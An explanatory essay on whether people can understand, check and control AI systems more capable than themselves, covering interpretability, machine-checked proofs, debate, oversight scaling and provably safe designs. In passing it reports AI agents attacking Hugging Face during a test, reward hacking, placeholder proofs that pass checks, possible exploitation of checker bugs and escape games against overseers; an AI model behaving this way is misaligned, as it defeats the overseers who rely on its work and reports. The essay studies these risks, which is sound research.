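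A short explanation can also be exact if it answers a narrower question. Yampolskiy describes a system that uses 100 facts about an applicant to decide on a mortgage. He argues that an explanation citing only the two most important facts is inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed. But suppose an applicant needs a score above zero, the two main facts contribute −8, and the other 98 can add at most 5 in total. Then the explanation that those two facts ruled out the loan is accurate, even though they don't determine the exact score. In a neural network the facts interact, so we would need to prove that the limit of 5 holds, which may be difficult.

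Even an exact explanation may be too long for anyone to follow. Yampolskiy gives the example of a chess program that explains why it sacrificed its queen by showing that this forces checkmate in 12 moves. If the opponent has only one legal reply each time, a person can follow the whole explanation in a minute. With three replies each time, it has $3^{11}$, or 177,147, lines of play. Nobody would read them all, though a player could check any one of them and a simple program could check the lot. (People can often check an answer that they could not have found.)

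Two of Yampolskiy's other arguments are weaker. He predicts that nobody could grasp a concept that required an IQ above 250, since no one has ever scored so high. But an IQ score ranks one person's test performance against other people's, and doesn't measure what a group can work out over years with paper and computers. He also appeals to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which implies that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic cannot prove some true statements. If decisions are like mathematical statements and explanations are like proofs, some decisions will have no explanation. Yet a computer reaches each decision in a finite number of steps, and a record of those steps proves that the program gives that output for that input, although there may be no proof that the decision was right.

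### Can anyone answer even one question with certainty?

People rarely need to know everything about a system at once. But a commenter on Gao's essay, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, argues that to be certain of the answer to even one question, a person must know the whole system, because they must show that there is "no hidden structure anywhere in the AI" that would make the answer wrong. On this argument, looking up the details for each question as needed doesn't avoid the problem, even given enough time.

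The commenter is right that certainty about one answer requires some knowledge of every part, but that knowledge can be very coarse. Engineers can calculate whether a floor will hold without listing the furniture, as long as they know the most the furniture could weigh. This abstraction replaces the details of a part with a limit on what it can do. In a neural network with most of its connections removed, for example, a computer can check whether any path leads from a given neuron to the output. If there is none, the neuron can't affect the answer, whatever it computes.

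Ordinary networks are much more densely connected, so the limits tend to be too loose. Suppose an explanation favours one answer by 2 points but leaves out 1,000 parts, each of which can shift the score by at most 0.01. Together they could shift it by 10, so the explanation doesn't prove that the network will give that answer. If their effects were random and independent, the total would typically be only about 0.3, and the answer would almost certainly stand. But the parts of a hidden mechanism would work together, so their effects would not be independent.

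The commenter once hoped that careful but unproven arguments of this sort would make explanations far more robust, but has become less optimistic. When researchers switch off one part of a language model, other parts sometimes compensate, which makes the first part look unimportant. Some attention heads also work against the model's final answer. These difficulties are practical and do not prove that understanding is impossible. Some researchers who want rigorous explanations do not demand certainty. *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, 2026) proposes ARC's test of matching random sampling as a practical intermediate target.

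### Dividing the work among many people

No single person has to understand the whole explanation of an AI system. According to AI Frontiers, a terabyte-sized model probably has no succinct explanation, but many people could share the work of reading a long one. A terabyte of text would fill about 330 million pages of 3,000 characters. At a page a minute, one person would need about 2,800 working years to read it, so 2,800 people could read it in one.

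If each person took one part of the system, the group would still have to work out how the parts affect one another. A system of 2,800 parts has about 3.9 million pairs, not counting larger combinations. Dividing the work therefore succeeds only if most parts interact in a few known ways, as they do in an airliner.

Mathematicians have similarly divided up the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of a certain kind of symmetry. The proof takes up more than 10,000 pages by about 100 authors. It also shows how a divided explanation can fail. In 1983 a leader of the project announced that the proof was complete, partly because he wrongly believed that a colleague had finished one of the cases. Two other mathematicians published the missing part, more than 1,000 pages long, in 2004.

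*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* compares AI researchers with biologists, who study systems that nobody designed and are not discouraged by the complexity. A neural network should be easier to study, since it is a closed, deterministic system that people built. Researchers can record every neuron and rerun the same input with one change, which no biologist can do with a living brain. Even so, the results of these experiments may not add up to a short explanation.

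### Predicting a better player

The argument that depends most on competence itself is about prediction, and people usually illustrate it with chess. If a weaker player could foresee every move a stronger player would make, the weaker player could make the same moves and play just as well. Since the weaker player by assumption plays worse, they can't foresee every move.

This argument is sound for a person thinking unaided. A person with a chess program's complete code and enough time could calculate its next move with pencil and paper. They would then play as well as the program, so the argument still holds, but their ability would come from the calculation. For a large neural network, the calculation amounts to running a copy of it. Running a copy can show what the system will do on an input that people already have, but it won't identify which inputs they should worry about.

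Anyone can predict the result of a game without predicting the moves. Chess organisations rate players with the Elo system, in which a player rated $D$ points above an opponent should on average take this share of the points, counting a draw as half:

$$E=\frac{1}{1+10^{-D/400}}$$

For a difference of 800 points, $E$ is about 0.99. A spectator who doesn't know the rules of chess could use the formula to forecast the winner, because the ratings come from past results and the formula contains nothing about how either player thinks.

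The forecast works because everyone knows the players' goals. Suppose a strong program's goal were instead to make its games last as long as possible, and the spectator didn't know this. The spectator would wrongly expect a quick win from a good position, and the program's skill at avoiding one would make the error worse. With an AI system whose goal came from training, people may know only the goal they meant it to have, and a faulty goal can produce the same behaviour in every situation they have tested.

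Knowing a system's goal isn't always enough to predict what it will do, either. A chess player can foresee a loss without knowing which pieces will go first, and in the real world, what is lost along the way may be what people care about. Someone who knew that OpenAI's agents were trying to do well on a coding test might have predicted a good score, but not the agents' attack on Hugging Face during the test.

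Some predictions about an AI system hold regardless of its goals. Fox argues that no machine, however intelligent, can break the laws of physics or compute something that no Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, could compute. He is wary of claiming further limits because experts have repeatedly been wrong about what machines would never do, such as beat a top player at Go. In a small enough environment, physical limits and fixed rules are enough for a person to be sure of a result. Someone who has memorised how to draw at tic-tac-toe will never lose, even to a superintelligence. Few tasks that matter for safety are this confined, although people can make some of them more confined by restricting what a system can access.

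### Would a transparent system still surprise its makers?

In his report on power-seeking AI, Carlsmith distinguishes two barriers to understanding. The first is opacity, which means that people can't see how a trained network arrives at its behaviour. Research may remove this barrier. The second is that people may struggle to predict an agent whose thinking is more sophisticated than their own, even if they can see how it works. If safety depends on prediction, even complete interpretability might not make such an agent safe.

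Either barrier can occur without the other. Programmers who write a traditional chess program know what every line of it does, yet it can beat them with moves they did not expect. Conversely, nobody can fully explain ARC's 432-parameter network, but anyone who can find the second-largest number in a list can predict its answer about 95% of the time.

There is already some evidence that research can make opaque systems easier to understand. Amodei recalls that for decades most people thought it was impossible to see what models were thinking, and researchers have since found readable parts in some of the largest. Research cannot make similar progress against the chess argument, which is a matter of logic. *interpretability will not reliably find deceptive ai* is pessimistic about every kind of safeguard against superintelligence because it is extremely hard to work out how a much smarter system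 could evade one's plans. The essay leaves three options: not building such a system, relying on less capable automated researchers to find better methods, or accepting safeguards that are not fully reliable.

But removing the first barrier would also lower the second. People can forecast a better player's success when they know the player's goal, and they might learn a system's goal by looking inside it. If researchers found that a system was trying to escape their control, they could decline to run it without having to foresee how it would escape. Carlsmith's second barrier would still matter for systems with acceptable goals, because they might pursue those goals in harmful ways that nobody had thought of.

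This depends on the system having a goal that researchers can find. A network's goal may not be stored in any one place, or the network may pursue different aims in different situations. Further training may also change those aims. Researchers would have to check each system for these problems, and so far they have only partial methods for doing so.

### What the arguments rule out

Only the chess argument rules out complete understanding because of competence, and it applies to people working without a computer. They can't foresee every choice of a system that chooses better than they do. The capacity argument makes it likely that no individual will ever hold a complete explanation of a large model, but because of the model's size and tangled connections rather than its competence. ARC's network remains unexplained even though it would fit on a single page and a careful child could do its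 task better. None of the arguments proves that a large group of people with computers could never fully explain a more competent system.

Rice's theorem and Gumbau Mezquita's extension of it rule out only general verification methods. This limit matters less to a developer, who can choose a design that is easy to verify, than to a regulator who has to assess whatever companies submit or a company whose AI writes its own successor. Both the regulator and the company are closer to the situation in the theorem, but they can still refuse to approve what they can't verify if they are willing to reject some safe systems.

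All four arguments allow for partial understanding that matters for safety, such as knowing a system's goals, what it can't access, or how much the unexplained parts could change a result. Yampolskiy argues that this isn't enough, because there is no such thing as partial safety when human survival is at stake. But his standard is 100% safety, which no bridge or vaccine meets, and proving that nobody can reach it doesn't show whether the remaining risk is one in ten or one in a billion.

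## Can people check work they could not have done themselves?

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Someone who looks for the factors of 8,633 by trying one prime after another will fail 23 times before reaching 89, but confirming that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes a single multiplication. Even the fastest computers can fail to factor a 600-digit number, yet a laptop can check the factors in an instant.

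People may be able to rely on work far beyond their own ability if they can check it. The factors of a number are easy to check because everyone agrees on what makes them right, and because the answer contains everything needed to test it. Formal mathematical proofs have both advantages. Chess players agree on what winning means, but they can seldom prove that a move leads to a win. Much of the work people want from AI, such as advice, plans and research, has neither advantage.

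### A proof that nobody has read

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. That is probably more Lean code than people have ever written, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). Reading it at ten seconds a line would take more than five years without a break. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one checking program accepted the whole proof in less than 28 minutes.

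A formal proof goes all the way down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic, as Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, explains. A miniature version, for the claim that every multiple of 4 is even, might run like this:

1. Any multiple of 4 is 4 × k for some whole number k.
2. 4 × k equals 2 × (2 × k).
3. 2 × k is a whole number, so the original number is twice a whole number, which is what "even" means.

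A program can check each step of a proof against a short list of permitted moves, without any explanation of why someone thought of splitting the 4 into 2 × 2. Most of the ingenuity in a hard proof goes into choices like that one, and a checker can verify the proof without it.

In Lean, a small program called the kernel does the final check. People therefore need to trust only the kernel and the wording of the theorem, not Claude or any of the 17 million lines.

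The day after the release, the people who maintain Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, certified the proof. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) gives their reasons. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted an inert copy of the proof, so malicious code in the original could not have interfered. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, so it relies on no extra assumptions.

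On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines that proves the same theorems. It also passed all of Rubinstein's checks. Reading it at ten seconds a line would take about nine days without a break.

### Could the checkers be wrong?

In July 2026, Lean's kernel accepted an invalid "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Ramana Kumar published the "disproof", which was produced with the help of AI and exploited a bug in the kernel. It also passed an independent checker called nanoda. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that this copy of nanoda was a week out of date and had a different bug, which its developers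 had since fixed. Lean's developers fixed the kernel within an hour of receiving a report that isolated the problem.

Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) doubts that independent checkers add much, because its author knows of no case in which one caught an error that a kernel had let through. That is a fair criticism of the record so far, but the false proof needed separate bugs in two programs, and it would have needed more bugs to pass the larger set of checkers that examined the Riemann proof.

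Some people worried that an AI system might look for such a bug instead of doing the mathematics. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, had not seen one do this unasked, but thought the real remedy was a checker proven never to accept a false theorem. He supervised Claude as it wrote one, called con-leche, along with the proof. Nobody has to trust what Claude says, and a false theorem would also have to get past the other checkers. These safeguards matter because the process looks circular, since an AI system wrote a program that now checks AI-written proofs, and the official Lean kernel checked the proof about con-leche. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, adds that bugs could remain in the software that turns con-leche into a running program. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into another programming language, where the same bug is very unlikely to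 occur.

### What the check leaves open

A checker confirms that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but people still have to check that the statement is the one they intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog for mathematicians who are learning Lean, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that $a^n+b^n\neq c^n$ for all natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $n$ with $n \ge 3$. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and $0^3+0^3=0^3$, so the statement is false. People would notice this mistake because nobody could prove the statement. If a statement is true but weaker than intended, it can still be proved, so the mistake could go unnoticed.

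In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical papers, with Lean code for 290 of the theorems. In about 38 cases, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed it did.

Some statements are also very long. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem about symmetry whose proof mathematicians divided up among themselves. To be sure that the Lean theorem states the real classification, people would have to check about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author has yet to meet anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the rarest groups. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was easier to check because the definitions it uses were already in Mathlib.

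An automated system can pass a proof checker's basic checks without proving the result, even if the checker has no bug. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) describes another automated system's attempt to write the argument in Lean, a proof checker. Lean's library lacked some of the theory needed, so the system filled the gap with placeholders that passed the basic checks but proved nothing. A person with the right training can spot this, but Park fears that the United States is losing such people.

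Checking the Lean code also does not verify any English explanation that comes with it. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares OpenAI's written proof about the equations of fluid flow with the Lean version and finds that the two arguments do not correspond. The theorem holds because the formal argument is valid, but anyone who relies on the written argument has to check it separately.

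The check also does not show why the theorem is true. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, quoted in *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026), said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." Alpöge released no readable paper with the proof, which would run to about 60,000 pages according to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026). Rubinstein has started a guide with the help of three AI systems. The 265-page second draft still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove.

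De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that something only counts as a proof if it gives people understanding. Mathematicians have good reason to want understanding, since they use the ideas in one proof to find others. But someone who only needs the theorem to be true can do without it, and this is often the case for an engineer who relies on a safety property.

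### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Where no proof is available, people might narrow the gap between their ability and the system's by learning from it. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and plays far better than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract from it ideas that no human player had and teach them to grandmasters.

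AlphaZero explores many possible continuations before it moves. The researchers recorded the network's internal activity along the continuation it preferred ($z^+$) and along inferior ones ($z^-$). They then searched for the sparsest pattern $v$ that was at least as strong in the preferred continuation at every step $t$:

$$\min \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z^+_t \ \ge\ v\cdot z^-_t$$

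For plans that avoid something, the researchers reversed the inequality. Each pattern was a candidate concept. To find out whether a concept could be taught, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept, then tested that version on new positions. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They also dropped 27.1% of the remainder because games between human grandmasters could account for those patterns at least as well as AlphaZero's own games, which left fewer than 2 in 100 of the original candidates.

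Four leading grandmasters, all of whom had held a world championship title, then tried to solve puzzles based on 13 of the concepts. Each got three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, without explanation in words, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Together they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the continuations and in 24 of 51 afterwards. All four improved, one from 0 to 5 out of 12 and another only from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

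In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further up the board, provoking the opponent to advance a pawn, and then brought the bishop back to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance exposed the opponent's king, so AlphaZero could later give up its queen for a knight and a bishop and still come out ahead. Without that advance, the sacrifice would have lost. Beginners learn not to make such trades, and a grandmaster called one of the concept's ideas "not natural".

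Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept because so few people took part. No comparison group of grandmasters studied unrelated AlphaZero games, so the lesson may partly have taught the players to look for stranger moves in general. The new puzzles may also have been easier. Even so, the experiment is good evidence that people can learn some superhuman knowledge from examples. It can't show how much they could learn, because the researchers had discarded nearly everything that a weaker version of AlphaZero failed to pick up.

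Learning from a system is also different from checking whether it is right. The researchers marked a grandmaster's move as correct if it matched AlphaZero's, so if AlphaZero had a systematic weakness in those positions, the grandmasters would have learned it too. In chess, the researchers could find such a weakness by playing many games, but most areas of life have no test that is as quick and harmless.

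### Debate

An AI system that recommends a new policy or reviews the design of a dam produces work that no program can mark. Scalable oversight is the search for methods that let weaker judges supervise stronger systems on such tasks. The best-known method is debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. For a 200-page dam design, it would work like this:

1. Developers give two copies of a strong model the same question and assign them opposite answers. One has to argue that the dam is safe, and the other that it isn't.
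2. Each makes its case, reads the other's and replies, for a fixed number of rounds.
3. Each looks for errors in the other's case. The critic might point out that page 143 calculates the load for a half-empty reservoir.
4. A judge who knows less than either model reads the exchange, checks the disputed page and picks a winner.
5. If the developers are using debate for training, they reward the winner.

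The judge has to check one page instead of 200. This helps only if a false claim is harder to defend than to expose. It may not be if, for instance, the judge prefers a smooth answer to a correct one, or the false argument is too tangled to refute in a few rounds.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge asks it questions. Consultancy is closer than debate to how people use chatbots. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that judges in earlier experiments did worse with consultancy than with debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Human judges made many of their mistakes because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

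*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports one of the most direct tests with people. Non-experts chose between two statements on topics such as supersonic aircraft, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. About half began with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it at about 50%. When groups of judges made decisions by weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

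The direction of the effect is encouraging, but 57.6% is not much better than a coin toss. The study collected 507 human judgments over five experiments, so each figure is based on far fewer judgments. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions, but in their own analysis that gain was not statistically significant.

AI judges would be cheaper and faster than people, but debate helped them less consistently. Debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though the drop could be due to chance.

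*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) offers an explanation for these mixed results. In tests on code and logic problems, debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Debate did not help the two pairs of models that failed to meet these conditions. Most of the benefit came from one independent critique, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

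Weak judges may also do better when the advisers cooperate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two advisers work through their disagreement step by step. For one pair of models, this beat debate by 6.3% on average with the weakest judge, but debate did slightly better with stronger judges.

The most important training result of 2026 probably comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), in which a weaker model judged a stronger one. Debate led to less reward hacking, or cheating for a high score, than ordinary training on an AI judge's feedback. But accuracy levelled off below what training on known right answers could achieve. The paper also warns that models trained through debate will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them, and that a person overseeing a superhuman system may face quite different failures.

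### What happens as the gap widens

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight depends on the competence gap. They had AI models play four games in which one side tries to get away with something and the other tries to stop it. They gave each model an Elo rating for its skill on each side and plotted these ratings against its general ability, measured by its rating on a public site where people compare chatbots' answers.

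The researchers then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the stronger system were 400 points ahead in general ability. With that lead, people would prefer its answers about 91% of the time.

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one secret enemy among six players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
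| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% success rate is barely above the 50% a judge would get by guessing. It isn't directly comparable to the much lower rates in the other games, where a player who acts at random almost never wins.

These figures already assume the best use of intermediate steps. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. If $p_j$ is the chance that step $j$ succeeds, the chance that all $n$ steps succeed is

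$$P=p_1\times p_2\times\cdots\times p_n$$

Smaller steps raise the probability $p_j$ that each step succeeds, but more steps are needed. Three steps that each succeed 90% of the time all succeed only 73% of the time. The risk accumulates further if developers have to repeat the whole process for every new generation of AI. With a 10% chance of failure per generation, the chance of having no failures falls below half after seven generations.

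The estimates are rough because they come from lines fitted to the results of 2025 models playing a role, and a real system might behave quite differently. The hidden flaws in the code were also often obvious to people. The comparison between games is more useful than the exact percentages. In debate, greater ability helped judges but not debaters. In Backdoor Code, it helped the attacker more than the overseer, mainly because stronger models were more likely to write a flaw that worked. Engels and colleagues conclude that developers should look for forms of oversight in which extra ability helps the overseer more than the system being overseen.

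Another approach doesn't need a judge who can grade the strong system's work. In weak-to-strong training, which Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested in 2023, a strong model (the student) learns from the answers of a weaker one (the teacher), mistakes included. Researchers hope the student will learn the intended task without copying the errors. This is plausible if the errors are random, because they follow no rule for the student to learn. But if the teacher always accepts the same kind of confident falsehood, the student may learn to produce it, and the teacher won't detect it.

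### Which safety questions are like theorems?

A safety question resembles a theorem if someone can state it exactly and a simple program can check a proof of the answer. One example is whether a piece of ordinary software can ever write outside its own memory. Another is whether the controller of a drug pump can ever exceed a set dose. An AI system could write both the software and the proof, and a hospital could rely on them without employing anyone who could have written either. (Proving such things about a neural network is much harder.)

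Most questions about powerful AI systems are more like the dam review. Nobody can state exactly what it means for a plan to serve people's interests, or for a model to behave well once it has more influence. Even with the drug pump, a checker can confirm that the pump never exceeds the limit, but doctors have to decide what the limit should be. Park proposes requiring AI systems to state the claims behind important decisions in a form that a machine can check. That would give people a more reliable basis for part of the decision, though Park acknowledges that a proof can be valid but address the wrong question.

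In open-ended work, it is often easier to confirm that a fault exists than to confirm that there are none. If an AI critic reports that a program deletes the wrong file whenever a name contains a space, a person can create such a file and see what happens. If the critic reports no faults, it may have missed one or hidden it. People can therefore use a stronger system to raise objections to another system's work, but they can't treat a report of no faults as evidence that the work is safe unless they know how often the critic misses or conceals faults.

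## Can a powerful system be designed so that its safety can be shown?

Some researchers want every powerful AI system to come with a proof of safety, like the drug pump with its fixed maximum dose. They would decide what a system must never do before anyone trains it, then build it so that they can prove it never does.

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and 15 colleagues call this approach guaranteed safe AI. The group includes Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks. They think AI systems that could do great harm should meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear plants, and that testing alone can't show that a system meets them. They note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

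### The three parts of a guarantee

A guarantee of this kind needs a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically what will happen if the AI system produces a given output. The specification states which of those effects are acceptable. The verifier shows that the system, or each of its outputs, meets the specification according to the world model. All three are necessary because an instruction such as "open valve 3" can't be judged safe or unsafe without knowing what is behind the valve.

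Each part can be weak or strong:

| Part | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A model that experts have fully audited, or that follows provably from physics |
| Specification | The intuitions of a group of judges | Written rules that cover safety comprehensively |
| Verifier | Improvised tests | A proof, or a reliable upper limit on the chance of failure |

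Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10 and count only the top three levels as strong. Even the best testing programs, which examine a network's internal activity to choose their next input, rank below those levels.

The world model may be much easier to understand than the AI system. The rules of chess fit on a page, while a network that plays chess well has millions of weights. People who know the rules can check that a move is legal without knowing why the network chose it.

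### A gate for a power grid

Suppose two power stations supply a city. The line from station A can carry 60 megawatts (MW) and the line from station B can carry 70. An AI system uses the weather and fuel prices to propose how much power, $a$, station A should produce. Station B supplies the rest of the city's demand. Engineers expect total demand, $D$, to stay between 95 and 105 MW.

The proposal goes to a small program, the gate, which accepts it only if

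$$35\le a\le 60$$

Otherwise the gate sets A to 50 MW. A short proof shows that neither line will overload. Line A carries $a$, which is at most 60, and line B carries $D-a$, which is at most 105 − 35 = 70.

The AI system does not appear anywhere in the proof. The result therefore holds if the system is a network with a trillion parameters, if it is broken, or if it is trying to cause a blackout. But the proof assumes several things about the world:

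- Demand stays between 95 and 105 MW.
- Station B responds quickly enough.
- The lines can carry their rated loads, even on a hot day.
- The AI system has no other way to control the stations, such as a stolen password.
- The computer runs the gate exactly as its designers wrote it.

The last assumption can fail even if the software is perfect. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge.

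If a heatwave pushes demand to 112 MW while A is producing 40 MW, line B has to carry 72 MW and overloads, even though the gate works exactly as its designers proved it would. Engineers can reduce this risk with a monitor that checks whether demand is still in the expected range. When it isn't, the monitor switches control to a backup that sets A to 50 MW, which keeps both lines within their limits until demand passes 120 MW. The backup matters because switching the controller off may itself be dangerous, as it would be in a moving car.

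The guarantee also has drawbacks. If demand is certain to be 97 MW, setting A to 30 would be safe because B would carry 67, but the gate rejects it. The gate would also allow the AI system to switch A between 35 and 60 every minute, which might wear out the equipment. Preventing that requires another rule, and someone has to foresee the need for it.

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose putting gates like this throughout society. If terrorists used AI to design a virus, for example, the design program, the DNA synthesis machine and the drones meant to spread the virus would each require a proof of safety before working. Computer chips would run only AI programs that came with such a proof. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that this would hold against a superintelligence, because no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. The plan would require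 nearly every maker of such equipment worldwide to cooperate, since one unprotected synthesis machine could be enough for an attack.

### Can anyone specify "no serious harm"?

A ban on harmful chatbot advice is much harder to define precisely than a limit of 60 MW. Whether advice does harm depends on who receives it and what they do next, and people disagree about borderline cases. Developers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to find out what it believes. They could also choose something measurable, such as the number of complaints. A capable system might then reduce complaints by flattering people, even if bad medical advice still harmed some of them.

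Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a specification can be stricter than it needs to be, like the gate that rejects some safe settings. They add that engineers can specify the behaviour of a whole machine when they can't specify one of its parts. For example, nobody can define mathematically what a pedestrian looks like on camera, but a rule that a car must not hit anything is easier to state. A proof that the car obeys this rule would still need an assumption about how often the camera system misses someone. They also say AI could help people write specifications by finding cases where two versions of one give different answers.

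Some useful specifications are already simple. For example, nobody should be able to log in to a computer without the right credentials, and a DNA synthesis machine should never produce certain known pathogens.

In the second of these, the machine can check a DNA sequence against a list exactly, but the list won't contain a pathogen that an AI system has just invented. To reject new dangers, the machine would need a model of how a molecule's structure leads to disease. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that physics alone can't supply this model, because whether a molecule is toxic also depends on facts about human cells. Guarantees can therefore cover harms that people have already identified and can measure. A guarantee of "no serious harm" in an open world would also have to rule out all other serious harms, and nobody has written a specification for that.

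### What if the world model is wrong?

Suppose that the world model has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong at each step. If the verifier has proved that a system will be safe for $n$ steps according to the model, the chance that it will be safe in reality is at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

A grid controller that makes a decision every five minutes makes about 105,000 a year. If the model's chance of being wrong each time, $\varepsilon$, is one in a million, the formula guarantees only a 90% chance of a safe year. The true chance may be higher, since not every mistake in the model leads to an accident. Knowing $\varepsilon$ is the harder problem, because people have to estimate it from experience, as they would a failure rate.

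A model can allow for uncertainty by covering a range of possibilities instead of making a single prediction. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this for human behaviour, which nobody can predict precisely. The grid example, for instance, allows for any demand from 95 to 105 MW. But a wider range leaves the AI system fewer choices. If demand could be anywhere from 60 to 130 MW, the only setting that would protect both lines is $a=60$, so the city would not need an AI system to choose it.

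Yampolskiy quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that a provably safe general AI is feasible. Goertzel points out that a revision of physics could make the proof irrelevant, and suspects that any design simple enough to prove safe would need an impossible amount of computing power. The worry about physics seems the lesser one, because existing theories are extremely accurate under ordinary conditions and a specification can require the system to operate only in those conditions. Wrong assumptions about demand, human behaviour or password security are far more likely than relevant errors in physics.

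Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can plan well enough to threaten humanity, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. But the system's model might be encoded in its weights, where nobody can audit it. The system also needs only one working plan to cause harm, so its model can be wrong about everything else, whereas a safety guarantee has to cover every plan the system might try. Their stronger reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so a regulator can challenge them.

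### Cheaper proofs, harder specifications

Until recently, the amount of work a proof required was a good reason to dismiss the idea of proving a powerful system safe. The best-known success is seL4, the core of an operating system, which has about 8,700 lines of code. Experts took years to produce a computer-checked proof that it does exactly what its specification requires. In a US military research programme, verified components including seL4 withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, even on a helicopter with people aboard.

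The cost of formal verification has fallen sharply. Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) that Claude had proved security properties of 123 widely shared software libraries. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that Anthropic worked with Theorem, a company that specialises in such proofs, and took the libraries from a Google project that tests open-source software.

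The method starts from the libraries' existing fuzz tests, in which a program feeds in random inputs and watches for crashes. *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), from the Russian software news site OpenNET, describes how the researchers automatically turned each test into a specification. Claude then had to prove that no input of up to 64 megabytes could cause a memory error. There are more than $2^{500{,}000{,}000}$ such inputs, so no amount of testing could have shown this. The work also uncovered hundreds of bugs that the random tests had missed, and Claude prepared fixes for them.

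The result is narrower than the one for seL4, because a library can be free of memory errors and still give wrong answers. But the researchers avoided two common mistakes by deriving the specifications from existing tests instead of asking an AI model to invent them, and by proving properties of the compiled code that computers run.

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) shows how a false claim can become provable when it is mistranslated into formal language. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, but their examples come from other researchers. In one, an AI model had to translate into Lean the deliberately false statement that if $3^x=5$, then $3^{x+2}=51$. The right answer is 45. The model's translation made $x$ a natural number, and no natural number satisfies $3^x=5$. In logic, anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the translated statement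 was provable even though the original was false.

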